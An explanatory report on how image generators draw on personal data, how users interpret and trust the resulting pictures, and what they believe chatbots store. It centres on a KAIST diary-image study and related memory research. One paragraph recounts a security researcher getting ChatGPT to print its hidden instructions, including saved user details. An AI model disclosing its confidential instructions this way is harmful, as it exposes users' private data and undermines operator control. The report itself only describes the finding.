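# What people believe image generators do with their personal data, and how opacity affects their trust

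## What happens to personal data on its way to becoming a picture?

An image generator is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that makes new pictures from text, other pictures, or both. The first widely used ones worked almost entirely from a typed description. Newer products can also draw on personal data, meaning information about a particular person, such as photos, health logs, diary entries, listening history, and past chats. A user can ask for "my day" or "my dream house" without giving details, because the software takes them from records it already has. People create more than 3 billion images a week with the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), but OpenAI's figure does not separately count pictures made from personal data.

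Users see little of what happens between the request and the picture, so they form their own beliefs about it. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do and explain what it has done. A folk theory is an informal explanation of a system that ordinary users build from experience and hearsay, for instance that a generator draws rain whenever a diary entry sounds sad. The two overlap, but people can usually state a folk theory and pass it on, while a mental model may be only a set of expectations.

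Trust is the attitude that a system will serve a person well when she cannot check it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. They often occur together, but a person may doubt that a picture of her week reflects anything about the week and still paste it into her journal. Someone else may trust the app and never open it.

### From "draw my day" to a picture

Suppose a woman logs her steps, her mood and a few lines of diary every evening, and one night types "draw my day" into an app.

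The app needs some account of her day. In the simplest design, it uses what she typed into a form that evening. In other designs, the software picks from stored records, and might pass along her diary entry and step count but not the heart rate from her watch. Anything the software leaves out at this stage can't be used to make the picture.

A step count is only a number, so the selected data next has to be turned into a prompt, the text instructions the image generator works from. A language model, an AI system that produces text, usually does this. *Reimagining Personal Data* (Park, Kim and Lim, 2025) describes the process in unusual detail for an app that the three design researchers, from the South Korean university KAIST, built to study people's daily records. The app sends the user's entry to OpenAI's GPT-4 with seven fixed rules. GPT-4 returns a prompt, which the app sends to DALL-E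 3, a separate OpenAI model that draws the picture. Under the rules, GPT-4 must extract keywords from an interpretation of the data, avoid depicting the data itself, keep numbers and letters out of the picture, make the image hard to associate with the data, vary subject and mood, use one of a list of styles, and return only the prompt.

On her second day, one participant who tracked her step count and heart rate got a prompt for a bamboo forest at dawn, with mist, a brook and small birds, in the style of a Chinese ink wash painting. The prompt mentioned neither her steps nor her heart rate. The researchers' rules called for this distance from the data, and their list of styles included ink wash painting, so the distance does not show that the model had found something deep in the numbers.

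Prompt rewriting, in which a language model turns the user's request or data into a longer prompt, happens to ordinary requests too. OpenAI explains in its developer guide that the chat model automatically revises the prompt before an image model uses it. The guide gives the example of a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, makes both animals "cute and friendly", and adds a "warm, heartwarming style" that the user had not asked for. If the request had been about the user's own family, the same addition might well have looked like a judgement about the family.

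Then the generator makes the picture. DALL-E 3 is a diffusion model. To build one, engineers add random speckle, called noise, to a great many captioned pictures and train a model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt at each step, until an image is left. The result depends partly on the starting noise.

That noise comes from a formula, and the formula starts from a number, the random seed. The same seed always gives the same noise. So the same model with the same settings, prompt and seed will give the same picture again, apart from small differences that the hardware can introduce. A new seed gives a different picture from the same prompt. In symbols:

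$$p = L(q, d, r), \qquad \text{picture} = G(p, s)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $d$ the selected data, $r$ the standing rules, $L$ the language model, $p$ the prompt, $s$ the seed and $G$ the generator. In a system of this type, personal data can reach the generator only through the prompt. The seed contains no information about the user, since the software normally picks a new one each time. If the woman presses "regenerate" and gets a gloomier picture of the same day, the change may come from the seed alone.

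Variation between pictures may also come from the prompt, because language models also choose words partly at random, and two runs on one diary entry can produce two different descriptions. This makes casual observation hard to interpret. While preparing the study, Park spent 26 days making pictures with DALL-E 3 and found that the same prompt could give quite different, "non-overlapping" results. But she used DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT, which could reword her prompt before passing it on, so some of the variety she saw may have come from the rewording.

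### When the chatbot makes the picture itself

This arrangement has a weak point, because the language model passes only text to the image generator. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, blames the gap between prompt rewriting and the image model for failures such as pictures that included elephants after users had asked for none. The word "elephant" in a prompt, even after "no", can make a generator more likely to draw one.

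In March 2025 OpenAI moved picture-making into the chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents image generation as embedded deep in GPT-4o, the model that ran the conversation, and able to take images as input. In the same document OpenAI (2025) contrasts DALL-E, a diffusion model, with the new system, which it calls autoregressive. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the pieces before it, which is how language models produce sentences. Chance enters differently as well: the software does not start from a field of noise but makes a weighted random draw at each piece. (A seed can fix those draws too.)

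When one model handles both the conversation and the picture, the prompt is no longer the only way personal data can reach the image. A diary entry, a photo or a remark from ten minutes earlier can affect the result without a person or machine first describing it.

The contrast is only partial. One sample picture in OpenAI's launch announcement shows a whiteboard with a small diagram in which an autoregressive part feeds a diffusion part that produces the pixels. OpenAI's current image models also still rewrite prompts, according to its developer guide. Some newer products can do much more work on a short prompt before any drawing starts. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), for example, adds reasoning and live web search.

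### Four ways in for personal data

In the simplest case, the user types or logs an entry. In the KAIST app, each participant had a form that matched what she already tracked, such as mood, songs or study hours. Some people skip the form and write the prompt themselves, so they know exactly what went in. *Studying Self-Care with Generative AI Tools* (2024) describes a two-week diary study in which two of the researchers used an image generator as a mood diary. One typed lines such as "I am excited and enthusiastic for work, I'm on the bus" and pinned the results to an online whiteboard.

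Uploading a photo is just as deliberate, but the photo may contain more than the user has in mind. Someone who means to share her face may also share the kitchen behind it. Current models keep a good deal of such detail, and OpenAI advertises its September 2026 version as better at preserving the subjects of reference photos. The announcement promotes a shared prompt that shows people as they would have looked in the 1980s, with the period details coming from the prompt and the model rather than the user's photo.

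A chatbot with memory stores or summarises details from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones, so personal data may reach it even when the user supplies none that day. In spring 2025 a security researcher got ChatGPT to print the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, and published the results in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. The instructions contained a list of saved facts, notes on the user's preferences and past topics, personal details such as name, profession and city, and the user's own messages from about 40 recent chats. They also included the tool for making images, so a request for a picture in a new chat could arrive with these details attached.

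The researcher relied on the chatbot's output about itself, and chatbots make things up. He checked the findings on two accounts and still warned that some might be inaccurate. He also tested the chatbot's memory, not its pictures, so the work is evidence that the details were available when someone asked for an image, but it doesn't show how much they changed the image. At the time, users could manage the list of saved facts but could not inspect the profile that ChatGPT built from their chat history.

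Connected accounts give image generators the widest access to personal data. In a current example, Google announced a feature of its Gemini chatbot on 16 April 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. The feature connects the image model Nano Banana 2 to Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use data from a person's other Google services. The sample prompts in Google's *New ways to create personalized images in the Gemini app* are as short as "Design my dream house", and Gemini fills in the rest from what it has gathered about the user's tastes. On 29 June Google made the feature free to all eligible users in the United States. *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* (Sharon, 2026) lists Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search as data sources.

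The feature uses facts about the user's tastes and habits as context, so that a picture of "my desert island essentials" can include things the user never mentioned. It uses photos as visual references, relying on labels that people have already put on friends, relatives and pets in their photo libraries. In an example from Engadget's *Gemini can now draw on your Google data to personalize the images*, a user asks for a hand-drawn illustration of "mom", and Gemini should find the right face through the label. Google concedes that Gemini may not pick the photo or detail the user had in mind. The user can then correct it in words or choose another photo, and a Sources button shows which photo Gemini used.

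Connecting the accounts is optional. But once a user turns on Personal Intelligence, it applies to every request by default unless she switches it off in the Tools menu, according to the Ukrainian-language article *Gemini тепер безкоштовно робить персональні зображення для користувачів із США* (Сизов, 2026). A user who agreed in March to get restaurant tips might not think of that agreement when she asks for a drawing in July.

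In October 2026, Google revised its privacy policy so that material from Gmail, Drive and Photos can shape advertising when users connect it to Google services that show personalised ads. The change does not affect how Gemini makes a picture. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) notes that, by default, Google still does not use that content for ads for everyone else. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the practical effect on ads in AI Mode, the chatbot-style part of Google Search.

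### What the user sees and what stays hidden

Image generators also run checks that users notice only when something is blocked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request before it reaches the image model, on all text and images going in, and on the finished picture before the user sees it. Together with the earlier steps, these checks give roughly the following division, though products differ. The KAIST app was more open than most because a button displayed the prompt, but not the seven rules behind it.

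| Step | What the user can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the data | Her own entry or upload; the list of accounts she connected | Which memories, emails or searches the system used, unless the product names them |
| Writing the prompt | Her own request | The rewritten prompt, unless the app displays it; the standing instructions |
| Making the picture | Sometimes a rough preview | The seed and all the calculations |
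| Checking | A refusal, if there is one | The checks themselves and any picture they block |
| Showing the result | The picture | Which parts of it came from her data |

A system is opaque when its users cannot see or follow how it got from input to result. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the method itself. She wrote about systems that sort things, such as spam filters, but all three also make image generators opaque.

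Secrecy is the easiest to recognise. OpenAI did not publish the full design of GPT-4o's image system, so outsiders had to guess at it. The technology site heise online presented its article *Image generator from GPT-4o* as an analysis based on assumptions and observations. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) trained a classifier to tell apart pictures from two known kinds of generator, then used it to infer from GPT-4o's pictures which kind it used. An ordinary user has little hope of learning a design that specialists have to infer from the output.

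People who lack technical knowledge can miss information that nobody is keeping secret. OpenAI's developer guide explains where to find the revised prompt, but retrieving it takes a few lines of code, which effectively hides it from most people who ask a chatbot for a picture.

Complexity keeps a generator opaque even when the other two causes are gone. An engineer can inspect every numerical setting in the generator and still be unable to say why the mist in the bamboo forest is thick on the left, because no single setting links a low step count to mist. A product can therefore show the user which photo it used, and even the whole prompt, without making this part of the process any clearer.

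People easily confuse opacity with ambiguity and randomness. A picture is ambiguous if a person can reasonably read it in several ways, and a process is random if chance helps settle its outcome. Each of the three can occur alone. A coin toss is random but not opaque, while a pocket calculator is opaque to nearly everyone who uses one, even though its answers are neither random nor ambiguous.

The bamboo forest involves opacity, ambiguity and randomness, and a different change would reduce each one. If the participant clicks the button and reads the prompt, the process becomes less opaque, but the forest could still stand for a restful day, a long walk or nothing in particular. If the app fixed the seed and the wording of the prompt, the forest would come out the same every time but be no easier to interpret. If the researchers had dropped their rule against numbers and let GPT-4 include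 a signpost with her step count in the prompt, most of the ambiguity would have gone, but the generator would have been just as opaque and random. Park and colleagues let participants read the prompt if they wished, but wrote rules meant to keep the pictures varied and hard to tie to the data. They treated the opaqueness and uncertainty of image models as material for design, on the theory that a picture with no settled meaning gives people room to find their own.

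## What did people make of pictures drawn from their own daily records?

Park and colleagues built their app to see how people would use pictures generated from their own records day to day. Sixteen people in South Korea used it for 21 days and made 1,380 pictures from their step counts, moods, screen time, music and diaries. The study is the most direct evidence available on how people interpret these pictures.

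### The trial behind the rules

The first author, Soobin Park, began with herself. She spent 14 days trying keywords and phrasings in ChatGPT until she had a prompt that turned personal data into usable pictures. She then used it on her own records for 12 days. For the first six she used many kinds of data, including sleep, schedule and screen time, and for the last six she used only music and mood, because they had given her the most to think about.

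On one of those days she had played upbeat songs while feeling low, and the picture of her music history seemed to her to reveal her innermost feelings. She wrote that perhaps she reached for her brightest and most familiar songs when she was most melancholic. From notes like this, the researchers identified two qualities they wanted to keep. The first was "unknowable interpretation". Park could not follow how the system got from data to picture, so she took the picture as somebody else's reading of her, which she then had to interpret herself. The second was "serendipity of visual representation", meaning that each new picture from the same data gave her another way to look at the day.

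The seven rules turn these qualities into instructions for GPT-4. Some keep the picture at a distance from the data to keep its interpretation unknowable, and others call for varied subjects and styles to create serendipity. The ban on numbers and text also protected privacy, because both had appeared in some of Park's pictures and she worried that a picture might reveal where she worked or lived.

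The rules require GPT-4 to use a different style for each picture, but in the set-up the researchers describe, each request contains only the instructions and that picture's data. GPT-4 had no list of the styles it had already used, so any variety from day to day came from differences in the data and from chance.

Park sometimes read the prompt behind a picture and sometimes avoided it so that she could interpret the picture without it, so the app showed the prompt only when users pressed a button. Several pictures from one day's data had given her different thoughts, so the app let users regenerate pictures as often as they liked and saved every version.

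### Three weeks with the app

The researchers chose ten women and six men, aged 20 to 27, who already tracked something about themselves every day and showed a strong interest in thinking about it. A week before the study began, Park explained its aim to each of them and set up their entry forms. For one woman, GPT-4 had four numbers to work from, which were her step count, distance, calories and peak walking time. For another, it had a written account of the time, place, people, situations and emotions of her day.

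Participants had to use the app at least once a day and keep a diary about it, with a reminder at 9 p.m. Once a week they also listed ideas for using the pictures and picked some to try. At the end, the researchers interviewed each person for about an hour, paid them 150,000 won (about $112), and sorted the interview transcripts and 336 pages of diary into themes.

The 1,380 pictures average about 86 per person, or four a day, although the task required only one use a day. This is the study's best behavioural sign that people wanted to see more, but a few very keen users may have raised the average.

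### A second opinion on the day

All 16 participants said the pictures reminded them of the circumstances and feelings behind their data. One participant, P7, who had received the bamboo forest, had always treated her step count as just a number. Now she asked herself why she had walked so much that day and where she had been going, and she remembered the rush that had worn her out. For seven people, remembering in this way became the main reason to use the app. Two men who had started using it to manage study time and keep up their running came to treat it more like a journal.

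Participants thought the AI had somehow picked up their feelings and put them into colours, objects and weather. P16, who logged his to-do list, thought the AI had used "ominous purple clouds" to express how he felt about a task he had finished. P4 believed one picture conveyed the "fantastical feeling" of a joyful moment. The researchers did not test whether these readings were right and chose not to analyse what was in the pictures.

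Several people valued their pictures as an outsider's view. P12, who logged his workouts, spoke of a "third-person perspective". P13, who logged study hours, found the result "more objective" than anything he could draw, and closer to how someone else might see him. P8, who logged her music, said a photo or drawing only gave her own view of an experience.

"Objective" is an odd word for interpretations from a language model that was instructed to be original and unexpected. The app did not display those instructions, which will often produce interpretations that seem to reveal something the diarist missed.

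Twelve of the study's 16 participants said that when a picture did not seem to match their data, the mismatch pushed them to reconsider the experience. P1, who logged her mood, had written only about the dark side of an event, but the picture also contained something brighter. It gave her "a moment of realization" that the event had not been so bad after all. She may have been right. But the rules were written to prevent an obvious match, so mismatches must have been common, and people mostly took them as insights rather than mistakes.

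Matches impressed people too. P3, who logged the songs she heard, wrote that one weekly picture summed up her thoughts "so, so, so, so well". If someone takes a match as evidence that the AI understands her and a mismatch as evidence that it has noticed something she missed, no picture can count against her belief. The researchers don't report that any one person reasoned this way throughout, but little in the study would have corrected someone who did.

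A few participants tried to check or decode what the AI was doing. P1 decided that it used colours to represent her emotions, so she made a palette from a set of pictures to find out which colour went with which feeling. P5, who tracked her habits, opened a prompt and found a phrase about something that had "changed from clear to cloudy". It fitted her situation so well that she felt she was confronting her emotions directly. Her form asked for the reason behind each day's rating, so GPT-4 may have had her own words about her day to work with. Seven people showed pictures to others and asked them to guess the meaning or the data. P12 reasoned that if a friend saw the same thing, his own reading might be correct. This is a fair test as long as the friend doesn't already know how his week went.

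Other habits made a good fit more likely without testing anything. Five participants regenerated pictures from the same data, and P4 did so to choose the one that best captured her day. The picture she chose fitted because she had rejected the ones that did not. She found choosing useful because it made her work out what the day had been like.

### P3 and the island

P3 went further than the others, drawing on her pictures during the study as she decided whether to study abroad. Her daily entries consisted of songs, lines from the lyrics, and the times she had listened. She began to read the pictures as a series. To her, the mid-July pictures showed the city of Daejeon as an island or a new place she was visiting. The 31 July picture seemed to show her looking at her old home, with the island now her home. She saw the same change in her three weekly pictures, where something unsettled slowly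 became solid.

She wrote that she had realised how well the system could "capture my underlying intentions and emotions", and that she had begun to feel more certain about where she was headed.

As Park and colleagues describe it, the system made each daily picture from one day's entry and did not carry the island story from one picture to the next. P3 connected the pictures herself. Her songs may well have changed with her mood, so the pictures could have shown a real trend, and she may have been making up her mind regardless of them. Still, P3 is the only participant in the study who both credits the system with understanding her and lets that affect her life. Her case comes closest to combining trust and reliance, as defined earlier.

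P6, who tracked her screen time, kept getting pictures of birdcages. She read the first ones as oppressive and a later one as a sign of freedom, and concluded that she was now managing her phone use in a positive way instead of just restricting it.

### Playing with the data, and being hurt by it

Some people changed their behavior slightly to see how it would affect the pictures. P4 changed her step count and said this was "like a game". P8 had noticed that her usual songs led to nature scenes about mystical love and the passage of time, so one day she played fast K-pop dance tracks, which she rarely enjoyed, and got pictures as fresh as she had hoped. Her test proves little, since a new picture from the old songs might also have looked fresh, but it shows a user forming an idea of how input relates to output and acting on it.

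Looking forward to the pictures also gave people a reason to keep records. P4 had rarely looked at her step count before, but now checked it more often because a picture would follow. P7 said that her other health app only tracked the data and nothing came of it, but here she was excited each day to see what would appear.

P10, a diarist, used to write down what had happened, but once she knew that her entries would become pictures, she made an effort to write about her emotions. This gave GPT-4 more emotional material to interpret and made the pictures more likely to seem emotionally perceptive.

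The vagueness of the pictures could be a relief to people who tracked their time. P2 had felt guilty about her phone use. She saw some pictures as showing time beautifully melting away and others as showing web exploration in a good light, and she decided she didn't need to be so negative about it. P3 and P11 posted pictures on Instagram, where followers could sense a mood without learning the details.

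The same openness did harm on bad days. P1 wrote that when a picture mirrored her sadness, she wondered, "Is this really what's inside me?", and felt more depressed. At other times a picture comforted her. P5 also thought that pictures might amplify negative feelings. Park and colleagues suggest that an app could ask about the user's mood before it reveals the picture, or let her set its emotional tone. They also cite earlier design research in which discomfort proved valuable, and leave open how much of it a designer should remove. P1's question suggests that believing the picture showed her inner state affected her as much as the picture itself. A gloomy picture is easier to dismiss for someone who thinks it is partly due to chance.

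### Co-interpretation

The researchers explain all this as co-interpretation, in which the machine interprets a person's data and the person then interprets the result. They take the term, which is older than today's image generators, from work by Mario Romero, Michael Mateas and others, some of it on a home system called Tableau Machine.

The prompt for P7's picture of the bamboo forest ended with a scene that "conveys tranquility, balance, and a sense of peacefulness". Someone who sees such a picture and knows it came from her data may ask what in her day was peaceful. She answers from memory, which the system doesn't have, and comes away with a view of the day that was in neither her data nor the picture.

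Park and colleagues call this a reciprocal process and an evolving dialogue, but most of the change took place in the participant. GPT-4 interpreted an entry once, and nothing in the described set-up sent the user's interpretation back to it. Users could change their data or press regenerate, but the next picture started from scratch.

Based on this, the researchers recommend that designers make the link between data and picture neither too obvious nor too complicated, a point they borrow from Romero and Mateas. If the link is too obvious, for instance if more steps always mean a longer road, the picture is only a chart and leaves nothing to interpret. People also have no reason to interpret a picture as being about them if the link is so complicated that the result seems random. The researchers suggest leaving out clear explanations and offering hints instead, such as the option to read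 the prompt.

The advice is sensible, but their study could not test it because everyone used the same rules. Nobody got an app with an obvious mapping or a looser one, so there is no way to tell whether interest rises and falls between the two extremes.

### How much weight the study can bear

Park and colleagues present the study as design-led and exploratory, and it works well as that. It shows that some people readily find personal meaning in such pictures and describes in detail how they do so. It can't show how common this is, because the participants were young, lived in one country, tracked themselves daily and had a declared interest in reflection. People who find data such as step counts boring might also be bored by pictures made from it.

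The lack of a comparison group matters more. The participants knew the aim of the study, wrote a diary every night and talked for an hour about what the pictures had meant to them. That routine alone would make many people think harder about their days. Without a second group doing the same with a plain chart, nobody can tell how much the pictures added. The claim that anticipation kept people tracking is also hard to test, since all of them already tracked daily before the study and had agreed to do so for three weeks.

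A smaller worry is that Park had several roles. She found certain qualities valuable in her own trial, wrote them into the rules with her colleagues, briefed the participants and made the first selection of quotations. Participants then reported much the same qualities, partly because the app was designed to produce them.

A count such as "twelve of 16" means that twelve people brought something up in a diary or interview, and the other four may have felt the same without mentioning it. The researchers chose three weeks partly to avoid habituation, so the study cannot show whether the excitement would have worn off later.

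Participants' remarks suggest that many credited the system with insight, but the researchers did not measure trust. They did not ask how much participants would rely on the system, or whether reading the prompt made them believe it more or less.

### Closer to the data, and further from it

Three other projects help with the question of balance because their designers linked data and result in different ways. *ContextCam* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone app that makes pictures from the user's surroundings and mood. *Mirror Ritual* (Rajcic and McCormack, 2020) put a camera and a screen behind mirror glass and turned facial expressions into poems. For *Envisioning and Understanding Orientations to Introspective AI* (Brand, Odom and Barnett, 2023), the designers invented a company, Meta.Aware, and filmed four products it might sell.

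| Study | Personal data | What people got | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Entries typed by the user | Pictures with a deliberately loose link to the data | 16 people, 21 days |
| Fan and colleagues | Location, screen text, facial expression, weather, music | Pictures on a theme the user picked | 16 people, 3 days |
| Rajcic and McCormack | Facial expression | Short poems | 15 people, at least a week |
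| Brand and colleagues | Imagined: dreams, sleep, sounds, goals | Videos of products that did not exist | 17 people, one interview |

In ContextCam, a language model chooses which of the five kinds of data suit the user's request and proposes three themes. The first two themes use the same selection, and for the third the software adds or drops one kind of data at random. Coloured icons show which data went into each theme, and the user can switch any source off. The KAIST app displayed much less, although its participants had typed in the data themselves and so knew what had gone in.

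In 240 conversations, users chose one of the proposed themes 92.9% of the time and typed an average of about one Chinese character per message. They rated their satisfaction with the pictures 5.8 out of 7. Some later turned off certain sources, such as location and screen text. Fan and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the system inferred what people wanted, but tapping a suggestion is also much easier than thinking of a theme. Their questionnaire covered enjoyment, engagement, ease of use and inspiration, but not trust, so we can't yet tell whether making the data visible with icons leads people to trust a picture more.

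One participant complained of getting a Western theatre instead of the Chinese one they had in mind, and another of getting a school playground unlike the one they knew. Fan and colleagues list these as failures. In the KAIST study, a picture that didn't fit led most participants to think again. This difference probably has more to do with the users' purposes than with the systems. Someone who wants to capture a particular moment by a lake can see that the picture is wrong, but someone who wants to know what she can learn about herself from her step count has nothing to check the picture against.

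Mirror Ritual is further from the data than either, because it takes only an emotion category and a confidence score from the person. Software sorts the face into one of seven categories, such as happy or afraid, and its confidence sets the strength of the opening word, so a face scored as 35% happy gives "glad" and one scored as 95% happy gives "ecstatic". GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had retrained largely on horoscopes and postmodern poetry, then continues from a phrase such as "You are glad".

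Twelve of the 15 participants in Rajcic and McCormack's study formed some emotional relationship with the mirror, and seven said they used it out of curiosity about how it worked or how it perceived them. One suggested that the mirror had noticed their absence the day before and mentioned it, although each encounter was independent of the last. This person held that belief despite knowing in outline how the mirror produced its poems. P3 supplied a connection between her island pictures in much the same way.

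The mirror study also offers some evidence about both failures, which the KAIST study lacked. When a poem was only a few words long, such as "You are frustrated", people were disappointed because they found the meaning too easily. Very long poems confused them with conflicting interpretations. At least five people withdrew when a poem was both nonsensical and unconnected to their lives. Many complained that their visits did not add up to anything, and the researchers concluded that participants had no clear motive to keep using the mirror long term. The researchers did not vary the length of the poems on purpose, but these observations support the advice about balance better than anything in the picture studies does.

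Brand and colleagues' evidence is weaker, since their participants reacted to videos and never lived with a product, but it helps explain why vagueness appeals. People wanted an AI to reveal patterns in their data, but found it unacceptable to be told definitively what the patterns meant. They liked abstract results because, as one AI researcher put it, "you get to decide how much of it you buy into". The designers were surprised that participants also liked blunt statements about themselves in a clone of their own voice. Some people experienced in introspection worried that such statements could become "self-fulfilling prophecies" for beginners. P3's growing certainty about her future fits this worry, though she welcomed it.

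### What has come since

The KAIST group does not seem to have published a follow-up study or the longer trial it called for. *AI as Reflective Resources*, the project page of CIxD Lab, which ran the study, gives the dates 2024 to 2025 and restates the aim but lists no later experiment.

In *Exploring the potential of AI-assisted self-representations in identity-focused art therapy* (Tóth, Kellerwessel and Ujhelyi, 2025), five people used the image generator Midjourney for up to 45 minutes to make pictures that represented them. They wrote every prompt themselves, so no software had read their records or rewritten a diary out of their sight. The generator still added details they had not asked for, and they interpreted those details as being about themselves. Tóth and colleagues compare the pictures to a projective surface, much like an inkblot in a psychological test. With five participants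 this is only a hint, but it suggests that people can see themselves in details they didn't ask for, even when they know exactly what they typed.

Two studies from 2026 deal with text instead of pictures. One, *Designing KRIYA*, describes an AI companion that discusses wellbeing data with its user. People often began to reflect when they noticed a gap between how they felt and what the data showed, and the gap commonly made them curious instead of self-critical. KRIYA offered its explanations as possibilities, and participants felt able to help interpret the data, which the researchers call co-interpretation.

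Athletes were less receptive in *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?* (2026), a study of reactions to AI-written workout summaries on a large fitness platform. The summaries caused tension by offering a ready-made interpretation while athletes were still forming their own. The researchers conclude that AI is better suited to finding patterns across many sessions, and that the meaning of a single workout should stay with the athlete. The KAIST participants enjoyed what these athletes resisted, an AI's interpretation of a single day. A likely reason is that a written summary states one interpretation, while a picture such as a bamboo forest leaves people free to disagree with it or decide it means something else, but no study has yet given the same people both.

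## What do people think the system knows about them and keeps?

The KAIST participants knew what information their app had because they had typed it in themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a picture of my life" has to guess what the software can access at that moment, what it has stored, and whether the company trains its models on her data. Researchers have mostly studied these guesses among people who use chatbots for text, but the findings are still relevant to images because ChatGPT and Gemini can use the same memories for both.

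### Who people think receives their data

In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, to book a hotel through two chatbots. An ecosystem here means a chatbot and the other services it can call on. Gemini (still called Bard during most of the interviews) searched through Google Hotels, and ChatGPT searched through the travel site Expedia. Participants used a made-up profile and stopped just before submitting the booking. They then drew a diagram of where they thought the information had gone, explaining it as they drew.

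The researchers found four mental models in the drawings and named each after the chatbot's role in it.

| Chatbot's role | Where the data goes | Trust in the chatbot | People who held it for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | To the chatbot, which does the work and passes data to its company | Separate from trust in the company | 4 |
| Medium | Through the chatbot to the company, which deals with the hotel service | Follows trust in the company | 4 |
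| Representation | To the company, because the chatbot and the company are the same thing | Same as trust in the company | 4 |
| Agent | To the chatbot, then straight to the hotel service | The company does not appear | 9 |

For ChatGPT, all 21 people held the agent model, which leaves out OpenAI. Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate.

Twenty participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. The researchers' explanation is that people found ChatGPT easier to understand because the Expedia icon showed them a familiar company handling the search. But of the nine people who held the agent model for both chatbots, eight worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT, so something besides their mental model must have contributed. Google's reputation may be one factor. Another may be that Gemini seemed to complete the booking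 itself, while ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish.

When a chatbot makes a picture, there is usually no icon like Expedia's to hint at who else receives the data. Someone who leaves the company out of her diagram of how a chatbot works may imagine that a family photo goes to the chatbot and comes back as a cartoon, without considering who else holds a copy. Others suspected that chatbots collect far more. One woman assumed that a chatbot would gather the websites she visited, what she watched on her smart TV, and maybe even what she ate.

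According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company collects prompts, uploads, the images Gemini generates, summaries of chats, "personalised insights", general location, and information from connected apps. The list covers everything Google may hold, and only a small part of it would go into any one picture.

### What people think the chatbot stores

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group, often people with some technical background, described software that summarises what the user says and stores the important points separately. Many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the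 feature.

The third group came closest to the truth. The first group's belief was reasonable but out of date, because a new chat generally did start from nothing before OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024. Some participants still opened a new chat to get rid of a bad instruction. That no longer guarantees a clean start, because the software can now pass along saved facts and recent messages, as the hidden instructions printed in 2025 showed.

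Researchers can measure what ChatGPT saves because European data protection law lets people request a copy of their records. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 regular users donated theirs. These showed that ChatGPT had saved 2,050 entries to memory for 65 of the users. To find out which entries users had asked for, the researchers searched the message before each one for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request, and ChatGPT created the rest unasked.

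A keyword search can miss requests phrased in unusual words, but the gap is too wide for that to change the result. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, allowed for typing errors and several languages when they examined the records of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also found that ChatGPT had created more than 95% of the entries unprompted. Users in both studies volunteered their records, and Dash and colleagues included only people with at least 100 conversations, so the findings may not hold for occasional users. OpenAI's documentation allows ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, so unrequested entries do not break its rules.

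Still, the finding contradicts a common reassurance. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to make an image describing my life* told readers that the chatbot "only remembers what you choose to tell it". Entries come mostly from what people type, but people rarely choose which remarks ChatGPT saves. Some entries also go beyond what the user said. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

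Dash and colleagues had another AI model compare each entry with the user's full history. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that the rating model didn't have access to. The paper's headline figure of 84% comes from a more lenient method, which counts shared words, and a long chat history will contain most ordinary words. The saved notes are therefore mostly faithful, but they contain enough errors that one could easily end up in a picture.

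The notes are also more intimate than many users would expect. Among the 80 participants, 35% had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy is to save such details only if the user asks. About half of all entries described a state of mind, most often something the person wanted and much more rarely an emotion. A portrait made from these notes would therefore tend to show a person's goals and tastes, whereas the KAIST pictures often started from how someone had felt that day.

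These studies counted individual saved entries, which now make up only part of ChatGPT's memory. Zaman and Hoque quote OpenAI's 2026 announcement of "dreaming", a background process that builds a profile of the user from many conversations. Someone who checks only the list of saved entries may therefore underestimate what the chatbot can use.

For *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of people making software with AI, 14 participants read their own saved memories. Their main concerns were privacy and whether the memories were appropriate to keep. Some preferred memory limited to a project, and others didn't mind personal entries as long as they led to useful results.

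### Does the system learn from their data?

People say a chatbot "learns" both when it looks up stored information and when its model is trained. When a chatbot mentions a user's dog, the software has usually looked up a stored note or an old message and added it to the request, without changing the model. In training, engineers use a huge number of examples to adjust the model's numerical settings, and everyone then uses the changed model. Deleting a note stops the chatbot from looking it up, but does not undo training that has already happened.

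Few people made this distinction in the early days of image generators. In *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation*, Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 35 visitors to a research open evening in Finland in 2022. Asked how such a system works, 21 (60%) showed no strong understanding. Thirteen described something like a search engine that finds existing pictures, and 11 thought the system mixed or combined pictures. Only four distinguished training from use. The sample was small and mostly students, and two thirds had never tried an image generator, so the results are best read as first impressions.

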